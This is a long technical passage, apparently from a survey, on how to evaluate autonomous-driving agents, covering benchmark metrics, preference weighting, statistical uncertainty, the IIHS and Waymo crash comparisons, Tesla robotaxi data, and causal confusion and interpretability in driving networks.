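An easier way to improve automatic judges may be to give them instructions based on the annotator's guidelines. With such instructions, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82% of the progress pairs. Without them, it agreed on 55.2% of both kinds of pair combined. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but much of the judge's difficulty may come from not being told whose standard to apply.

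Models trained on human preferences to judge driving are useful because fixed rules miss much of what people notice. Yang and colleagues give the example of whether a car yields at the right moment. They also list DriveCritic among the models that can supply rewards for training. If a developer trains an agent on DriveCritic's rewards, the evaluator needs fresh human judgements to test that agent.

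### Following the route

A score can also leave out something every passenger expects, such as following the route. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner et al., 2025) points out that the PDM Score has no check for this. The progress check comes closest, since it measures how far the path gets along the intended centre line, but a path that leaves the route can still earn partial credit. NAVSIM also gives each scene only the command that the human driver carried out, so an agent that ignores commands and guesses the most likely direction can do well.

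To test whether agents follow navigation commands, Wu and colleagues took junctions from NAVSIM and gave agents every command that the road layout allowed. Hydra-MDP, which scored around 90 on the ordinary test, failed to follow more than 30% of the alternative commands. It might have driven safely and comfortably but turned left when a passenger asked it to turn right.

Their new check, called NAVI, is 1 if the path ends in a lane on the commanded route and 0 otherwise. They multiply it by the PDM Score for each command and average the results:

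CM = (1/n) Σ_c NAVI_c · PDMS_c

where CM is the controllability measure and n the number of possible commands c. At a junction with two exits, an agent that always turns left and drives well enough for a PDM Score of 0.9 gets (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. NAVSIM would give it 0.9 if the human driver had turned left.

Wu and colleagues also trained an agent, NaviHydra, to predict the NAVI check. It scored 92.7 on NAVSIM but only 77.5 on their new measure, even though that measure was not held out from training.

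Multiplying by NAVI treats a missed turn like a collision, because both reduce the score to zero. That may suit a passenger in a hurry, but a cyclist would much rather the car miss its turn than cut across the cycle lane to make it. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by reporting route compliance separately. On longer drives, the car can take another route to its destination, so arrival matters more than any single turn.

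### Tesla's Safety Score and harsh braking

Tesla's Safety Score rates human drivers on factors such as hard braking, speeding and following distance. These factors are proxies for crash risk, since crashes are too rare to measure that risk directly for each driver. Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues note in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment* (2024) that measures based on acceleration help predict which drivers will crash. But a proxy that works well across thousands of drivers can still misjudge a particular event.

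A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², and 12 metres at 8 m/s². If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, only the harder braking can prevent the collision, and only if the driver reacts almost at once. A score that penalises every stop above 3 m/s² would penalise the driver for braking hard enough to avoid the child.

Driessen and colleagues warn that such a score could also make drivers hesitate to brake when they should. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues raise the same concern about insurance premiums that depend on hard braking. People may conclude that good drivers never brake hard, although hard braking is a common way to avoid a crash.

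To separate the cases, Driessen and colleagues compared a driver with openpilot, the driver-assistance software. One of the researchers drove three scenes in a simulator. In the first, he stopped gently behind two parked buses. In the second, he stopped behind them at the last moment. In the third, he braked hard for a bus that came out from behind a wall. The researchers then played the recordings to openpilot. It called for slowing down well before the driver did in the second scene, but at about the same time as him in the third, which suggests that nobody could have braked much earlier there.

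This was a demonstration with three scenes chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how often the method would be right. The comparison also carries over openpilot's own faults. If openpilot tends to detect hazards late, a driver who does the same will look blameless.

Sudden stops still deserve attention in automated cars. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises reports that they gave test drivers at Waymo and Zoox sprains and whiplash, often because the car reacted to debris that wasn't there. A useful metric would record the cause of each hard stop. An evaluator could report the rate of hard stops without a hazard and, separately, the share of sudden hazards that the car responded to in time. An agent that brakes less often should improve on the first measure without getting worse on the second.

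### "Careful and competent human drivers"

The law can set an expectation without saying how to measure it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This wording resembles the existing test for careless driving, which compares a driver with a competent and careful one. In June 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the principles should contain.

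The phrase sets a standard for how people should drive, which can be much higher than the average because many drivers are neither careful nor competent. Suppose drunk and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles but cause 30% of crashes. The remaining drivers then have a crash rate of 70/95, or 74% of the average. A car with 20% fewer crashes than average would be safer than human drivers as a whole but less safe than the sober, attentive ones.

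It is unclear which qualities the standard covers and how much of each it requires. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a study that describes a careful and competent driver by ten qualities, including patience, anticipation, caution and responsiveness. These can conflict at the busy junction, where a patient driver would wait but a responsive one would use a gap. Formal models don't settle this either. One model used in a UN regulation reacts later than real drivers, and another reacts earlier.

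Another open question is whether a car must meet the standard in every kind of situation or only on average. A standard met only on average would allow risk to shift onto vulnerable groups, which the Law Commission's 2022 report recommended against, according to Koopman and Widen's summary. They quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but a careful driver would hardly accept the additional pedestrian deaths.

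Regulators will therefore have to specify the situations, the reference driver for each, the permitted failure rate and how certain the evidence must be. Until they do, evaluators should state their own choices, because "as safe as a careful and competent driver" can otherwise mean many different things.

### Setting weights and publishing disagreement

An evaluator can begin by separating failures that people won't accept in exchange for any benefit from those they will weigh against other goals. Passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine belongs in the first group, which sets limits outside the score. The score then covers the second group, which includes waiting time, discomfort and small delays to others.

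To learn what people expect, the evaluator shows them pairs of drives through the same scene and asks which is better. The question should name a role, such as passenger or cyclist, because the same person may answer differently in different roles. It also helps to show the drives from the position of someone in that role and to vary which drive comes first. The drives should differ in more than one respect, so that people's choices show how much of one quality they will give up for another.

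A standard way to turn these choices into weights is a logistic model. Describe each drive by the seconds waited, w, and the braking it forces on others, b, in m/s². Its value to a group is U = −αw − βb, and the share of the group that prefers drive A to drive B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

The evaluator chooses the weights α and β that best fit each group's answers. Suppose passengers' answers give α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, while cyclists' give 0.01 and 2. In one drive, the taxi waits 40 seconds and nobody has to brake. In the other, it waits 10 seconds and makes a cyclist brake at 1 m/s². The model predicts that 73% of passengers prefer the shorter wait, but only 15% of cyclists. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 41%, a mild preference for the longer wait that neither group holds.

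The weights then need testing on cases that weren't used to fit them. Disputed cases, such as scenes where the new score and EPDMS rank the drives differently, are the most informative. The evaluator also needs a random sample of ordinary scenes, because using only disputed cases can make a score look much worse than it is, as happened with EPDMS in the DriveCritic test.

If 60% of people prefer one drive over another, no score can agree with a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time on that pair. The evaluator therefore needs several raters per case to estimate this limit, and should report it next to the score's agreement rate. If 60% of 25 raters prefer one drive, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 41% to 79%, so it is uncertain which drive most people prefer. With 400 raters, the interval narrows to between 55% and 65%.

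The evaluator should publish the questions, each group's weights and the cases on which groups disagree, but withhold some of the rated cases. The evaluator can rank the agents once with each group's weights. If the same agent comes first every time, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If one agent comes first with passengers' weights and another with cyclists' weights, the evaluator should publish both rankings and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to decide between the two groups.

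## How much driving is enough, and compared with whom?

Even a score with well-chosen weights comes from a limited amount of driving, so part of any difference between two agents is luck. How much driving an evaluator needs depends mainly on how rare the measured events are. A few thousand simulated routes may be enough to separate two good agents, while supporting a claim about deaths on public roads can take hundreds of millions of miles. That claim also depends on which human driver the evaluator compares the agent with.

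### Sampling error on a benchmark

In the results that Wang and colleagues compiled, the agent SimLingo completed 67.3% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an infraction, and SparseDriveV2 completed 70.0%. That is 148 routes against 154. If every run is independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = √( 0.673·0.327/220 + 0.700·0.300/220 ) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 2.7-point lead, from −5.9 to +11.4 points, so SimLingo could easily be the better driver. HiP-AD, with 69.1%, and DiffRefiner, with 71.4%, are just as close, and success rates alone can't put these four agents in order. With independent runs, a benchmark would need about 4,500 routes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points.

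Pairing the results route by route can reduce the error, because both agents drove the same routes. Routes that both completed, or both failed, say nothing about which agent is better. If b is the number of routes that only the first agent completed, and c the number that only the second completed, the standard error becomes

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 13 routes where SimLingo failed, and SimLingo on 7 where SparseDriveV2 failed. Pairing the results by route then gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 4.4. Pairing helps most when the agents fail on the same routes, which is likely if some routes are harder than others. Even so, a lead of six routes would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the agents disagreed on exactly six routes, all in SparseDriveV2's favour. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from the totals,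 so evaluators should publish the result for each route.

Repeating the runs with new random seeds reduces only the error from variation between runs of the same route. Suppose an agent always completes 60% of the routes, never completes 20%, and completes the remaining 20% half the time. If the 220 routes stand for a much larger set of possible routes, the standard error of its success rate is 3.1 points with one run per route and 2.8 points with five. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty comes from which routes were chosen. If the evaluator only wants to know how the agent does on these 220 routes, five runs cut the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.7. Repeated seeds can therefore show which agent does best on the benchmark routes without showing whether it would also do best on other routes.

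### Zero events and the rule of three

On the road, the worst events are so rare that a fleet may not have had any yet. Suppose such events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of none in m miles is e^(−λm). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

If no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports Tesla's claim, in which Tesla decides which incidents are "notable". Zero events in 0.38 million miles gives an upper bound of 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in several large US cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so the claim is compatible with a crash rate nearly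 twice theirs. A fleet that crashed as often as those drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of completing the same distance without a crash.

The distances are much longer for deaths. The national rate from the previous section is roughly one death per 74 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A single death raises that distance to about 350 million miles, because the upper bound on the rate after one event is 4.7 divided by the miles driven. If the national rate halved, both distances would double.

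In *Driving to Safety*, the classic paper on this problem, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the rate for human drivers at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone before they put the cars into service.

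Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo nevertheless says that it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them. In the four cities of the study described below, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million non-freeway miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. With so few expected, Waymo could show a lower rate only if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash.

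### Less severe crashes and near-misses

An evaluator gets an answer sooner by counting injuries, airbag deployments or near-misses instead of deaths. To use these counts to draw conclusions about deaths, the evaluator has to assume that the ratio of deaths to these events is the same for the agent as for human drivers.

Waymo's figures suggest that the proportion of injury crashes that are serious or fatal can differ a lot between drivers. It was about one in 18 in Waymo's human benchmark, but about one in 60 for its own cars. Predicting the reduction in serious or fatal crashes from the reduction in injury crashes would have given 82%, but the reported reduction was 95%. For another agent, predicting from minor crashes could overestimate safety, for example if the car never scrapes a bumper but sometimes enters a junction at full speed.

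Automated vehicles have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from all US operators by type and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes were counted. For turns across another vehicle's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. The single-vehicle result holds up well when Jang corrects for the language model's errors. The result for turns is less certain, because the reports' structured fields don't show which way the vehicles were heading. Because the mix is so different, it is doubtful that the human ratio of minor to severe crashes applies to automated vehicles.

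An evaluator can measure the rate of near-misses even sooner. However, the danger of a given gap depends on the driver. An agent that responds in 0.2 seconds can safely pass closer to a cyclist than a person who needs one second. To learn how often an agent's near-misses become crashes, the evaluator needs the crash data that near-misses were meant to replace. Near-misses are most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent and for finding where it has trouble.

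### The IIHS study of Waymo

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent comparison titled *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Operators filed 1,692 reports on 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a person was driving, as well as two with no usable description, which left 736.

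Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with police records. A robotaxi operator had to report any contact, but a person who scratches a bumper rarely calls the police. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved a Waymo, and 64 of those Waymos had no human driver.

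Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
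| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The standard error of a count of independent events is about its square root, which is 8 for the total of 64 crashes. This gives a rough 95% interval of 64 ± 1.96·8, or 48 to 80 crashes, which is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The human rate is far outside this range.

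Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, so the gap between Waymo's 50 million miles and the 222 billion that people drove in the same cities matters less than sceptics sometimes suggest. Using an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes, Waymo shows that once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, adding more human driving hardly changes the interval.

Results based on only a few crashes are much less certain. With three cyclist crashes, the true rate could be 62% below the human one or nearly four times as high. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million against 3.48 for human drivers. The paper reports this as 3% higher and the IIHS summary as 4% higher, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 13 per million, so the Austin result is almost no evidence of whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. The absence of deaths is also weak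 evidence. At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the full distance, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

### What the corrections do to the result

The judgement about police reports has the largest effect on the crash rate. Operators reported 372 crashes of driverless Waymos that met the study's other conditions. Counting all of them gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about gives 0.5, 88% less than the human rate.

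The finding that driverless Waymos have a lower rate of reportable crashes than human drivers still looks solid. Their rate would match the human one only if 203 of the 372 crashes had been serious enough to report, more than three times as many as the researchers found. When Jang had a language model apply a similar standard, it classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable instead of 21.6%. If the share for driverless Waymos rose in proportion, they would have had about 79 reportable crashes, and their rate would still be 61% below the human one.

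People fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues used the same judgement to deal with this, removing the Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported. They therefore didn't need to estimate how many human crashes are missing from police files. In its own analysis, Waymo adjusts the human count instead. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%.

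The comparison also has to account for road type. Driverless Waymos didn't use freeways during the study period, so the researchers removed freeways from both the human crashes and the human mileage. They could not match the human and Waymo data by type of street on the remaining roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve.

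Waymo's benchmark instead gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where the human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Correcting the IIHS figure for under-reporting raises it only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of streets, though the years differ too. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. Some weighting is reasonable because busy streets have more crashes, but readers should know how much of the 90% depends on it.

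Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare because they have no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the study, 31 were empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Jang, whose data include other companies, estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that the injury rate is lower, but it doesn't show how much lower the rate would be if every car were occupied.

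A crash rate cannot be calculated without mileage, whatever other corrections are made. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that the researchers considered reportable or possibly reportable, but it published no usable mileage, so they could not calculate its rate. The 68% figure therefore applies to one company in four cities up to 2024. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The researchers largely agree. They call their own method unsustainable as fleets grow and want regulators to require mileage reports by month and location.

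### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the crash lists and mileage so that others can check them. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (0.29 against 1.61).

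Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes compared with a predicted 58. Because the estimate rests on so few crashes, chance alone gives the reduction an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The percentage will change with each new crash, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

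The results vary widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than in the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's. These figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was usually hit from behind, which could reflect the other driver's inattention, unexpected braking by the Waymo or both.

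Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). NAMIC, an insurers' association, says its members need loss data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A car that crashes less often but needs a new laser scanner after each minor collision could still be expensive to insure.

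### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is harder to judge because the company releases little mileage data and redacts its crash descriptions. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all with a safety monitor in the car. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* cites the news site Electrek's estimate of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 29. Tesla says the average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' rate four times as high.

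Some comparisons exaggerate the difference. Jacobs sets the nine crashes against one police-reported human crash per 500,000 miles, a ratio of nine to one. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The national figures that Waymo cites are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human figure is about one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles. This reduces the ratio to about five and a half to one.

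Tesla's count probably also includes crashes that a person would not have reported. If only 22% were comparable to human-reported crashes, as in the IIHS study, three of the 14 would remain, or about four per million miles, which is close to the human rate. That share is probably too low for Tesla, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, the month the service began. Researchers can't properly determine which crashes are comparable while the descriptions remain redacted.

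Other facts count against Tesla. The safety monitors may have prevented some crashes. Tesla also changed its report on a July 2025 crash months later, from property damage only to an injury that required hospital treatment. Dagens gives Waymo's rate as one reported crash per 98,000 miles, and a fleet with that rate would have 14 or more crashes in 800,000 miles only about 4% of the time. Tesla's robotaxis have therefore probably crashed more often than Waymo's, although the two fleets drove on different roads and partly under different reporting rules.

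Later reports haven't settled the matter. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes within about two months of the Cybercab service's launch, but a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, says that Tesla's miles per collision have fallen for both the robotaxis and the supervised system in private cars. The share of the supervised system's miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% within a year. City streets are harder, so this change could raise the crash rate even if the software drove as well as before. The public evidence doesn't support a claim that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers, and it is too poor to show how much more dangerous they might be.

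### Which human driver?

All these comparisons use an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That average is the right reference for asking whether replacing today's traffic with robotaxis would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show whether the public would accept such a statistical standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that a rate below the human average doesn't make a vehicle "safe".

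Drivers of recent cars are a stricter reference, because their cars often brake automatically in an emergency. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo took part. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. This implies that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so using the stricter reference changes Waymo's result little.

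A sober, attentive driver is an even stricter benchmark. Waymo calls its version NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. In the illustration from the previous section, sober and attentive drivers crashed at 74% of the average rate. Applying that ratio to the IIHS study gives a rough estimate of 3.0 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be 57% lower than that, instead of 68% lower than the average. Waymo's rate would be higher than that of attentive drivers only if they crashed less than a third as often as the average driver.

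Waymo uses NIEON in simulation instead. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results don't show what an attentive person would have done. In a 2022 study of drivers responding to somebody else's mistake, Waymo added the NIEON model, which avoided 62.5% of the collisions, while the software avoided 75%. That gap is much smaller than in comparisons with the average driver.

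Researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more general model in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It applies active inference, a theory that people constantly predict what will happen next and choose actions that should lead to the outcomes they prefer and reduce their uncertainty. The model simulates when a driver responds to a danger and whether they brake or steer. An evaluator could run it many times on one of the agent's conflicts, such as one with a cyclist. If the modelled driver hits the cyclist in 900 of 1,000 runs, a collision by the agent is weak evidence against it. If the modelled driver does so in only 10, the agent failed to avoid a collision that almost any attentive person would have avoided.

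Both models start only after a conflict has begun, so they miss how often an agent gets into one. Suppose agent A gets into 100 conflicts per million miles and crashes in 2% of them, while agent B gets into 20 and crashes in 5%. A responds better in each conflict but has twice as many crashes. Good drivers avoid many conflicts by slowing down early, and a test of emergency responses doesn't measure this. A developer that helps write the model of the human driver its agent is compared with also has an interest in the result, so outsiders need to be able to run the model and check it against people who took no part in building it. Such a check can matter a great deal, since one of the two formal models mentioned in the previous section was slower than real drivers and the other was faster.

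It is sensible to report comparisons with both the average driver and a model of an attentive driver. The average driver's crash rate comes from real traffic but is a low standard. The model sets a higher standard, but only in simulation and only for the situations it covers.

### What a software update does to old miles

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but developers frequently change their software. The IIHS study covers 50 million miles driven through December 2024. In July 2026, Waymo announced that its sixth-generation system had begun to drive a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. The earlier miles are evidence about the new system only to the extent that it drives like the old one.

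An evaluator can make this assumption explicit by counting old miles at a discount:

effective miles = n + w·m

The upper bound on the death rate is 3/(n + wm), where n is the number of miles driven with the new version, m is the number driven with the old one, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles with the old version and 10 million with the new one, all without a death. If w is 1, the bound is 3/210 million, or 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about the national rate. If w is 0.5, it is 2.7, and if the old miles don't count (w is 0), it is 30. The claim that the fleet is as safe as human drivers depends on w, so whoever makes the claim should have to justify the value.

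Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because smaller groups of miles would give less certain results. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool data from different manufacturers. Pooled data can show whether a technology has reduced crashes so far, but a passenger wants to know about the version driving today. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles over 45 million miles, and an update then raises the rate to 2.0 for the next 5 million. The pooled rate is 0.65, which looks like a small change although crashes have become four times as frequent.

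Some evidence supports giving old miles a fairly high weight in Waymo's case. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies of much older versions found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, broadly in line with their own 68%. Waymo's crash rate in their study also fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, though with only 16 crashes in 2023, chance could explain the difference. Many past updates without an obvious setback justify some confidence in the next one, but they can't rule out a rare new fault.

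Large fleets can quickly detect a big rise in ordinary crashes. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 6.4 crashes in 5 million miles. If the evaluator raises an alarm at 12 or more, there is about a 3% chance of a false alarm and about a 63% chance of catching an update that doubles the crash rate. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could complete this check in weeks. Serious crashes are too rare for the same check. At Waymo's reported rate, 5 million miles would produce an average of 0.06 serious crashes, or 0.11 if the rate doubled, so the fleet would very likely have none in either case.

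## What behaviour cannot show, and what assessors ask for as well

Every method so far judges an agent by how it drives in the situations that arise during a test. Suppose agent A stops at red lights because it recognises them, while agent B stops because the car ahead does. If every red light in the test has a car waiting at it, both agents drive identically and get the same score on every metric, including held-out ones. The first time agent B reaches a red light with no car in front, it drives through. Behaviour is therefore all an evaluator needs only if a test can distinguish such agents; otherwise, somebody has to look inside them.

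### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of this problem. An imitation agent is trained on images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The agent learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A second agent, trained with the dashboard covered, has less information but drives better because it has to rely on the view of the road.

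Suppose a clip has 200 frames and the driver brakes from frame 51 to frame 80. The brake light follows one frame later, so it is on from frame 52 to frame 81. A rule that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only at frames 51 and 81, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. When the agent drives by this rule, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

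The brake-light car is only an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks (getting an underpowered car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. One version of each agent also received the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. The other received random noise instead, or the unaltered image. Both versions had the same architecture, learned from the same demonstrations and reached near-zero error on unseen recordings. The agents without the previous action approached the expert's results as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached them. In Pong, the agent that received the previous action had the lower error on unseen recordings but played worse.

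De Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving results from the video game GTA V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove 54% as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied a lot, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the network drive worse.

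To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They ran it in the environment with different subsets and worked out which inputs went with higher rewards. This recovered most of the lost performance on the two control tasks within tens of trial runs. They identified the misleading input from the agents' performance, without interpreting the network's internal numbers.

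Later work found the same problem in more realistic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators' reliance on the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion. The agents that predicted well on nuScenes from ego status alone are a related case. Developers have tried to remove such dependencies in training, as Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *CausalVAD*. However, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge. According to that paper, agents built on vision-language models drive better in closed loop, but it is unclear whether they understand causes or have learned new shortcuts from language.

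A closed-loop test would expose an agent with the brake-light kind of causal confusion on its first trip, so this confusion is a strong argument against open-loop accuracy but a weak one against judging agents by their driving. Agent B is harder to catch, because even a long closed-loop test will not reveal its dependence on a car at the red light if the simulator always places one there.

### Looking inside the network

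Researchers have begun to inspect driving networks directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a driving network that uses one camera. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal numbers as a small set of active features, which are often easier to interpret.

Groups of features that tended to be active together matched the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The instruction was one of the network's inputs, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers combined different images, instructions and past motions, the instruction and past motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features, and the remaining third involved the camera image.

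They also edited images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. Separately, they turned up each of these features and measured whether the planned path braked harder. If a feature that responds to a pedestrian helps produce the decision to brake, the two effects should agree. The effects agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half by guessing, and their correlation was only 0.17. An inspector who found a "pedestrian feature" in this network would therefore have little idea whether it makes the car stop.

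Even with a perfect list of features, the inspector would need to observe the car's behaviour to calculate a failure rate, because the rate depends on how often each feature fails on the road and how the car responds.

*CADET* comes closer to a measurement. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed a planner's internal representation of each road user in turn and measured how far the planned path moved. They compared this with a physical estimate of whether that road user could affect the car, based on its position, speed and type. In the agent SparseDrive, relevant road users had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant one had as much influence as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the usual open-loop metrics by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would hardly have shown up in them.

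This audit works only on agents that represent road users as separate internal objects, so it isn't independent of architecture. The physical estimate can also be wrong about what matters. A school bus stopped on the other side of the road is outside the car's path, so the method would probably treat it as irrelevant, although the law may require the car to stop for it.

### Changing the inputs

An evaluator can test whether an agent depends on a cue by changing that cue, without inspecting the agent's internals. Removing the car ahead while leaving the light red is enough to reveal agent B's dependency. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on six published agents.

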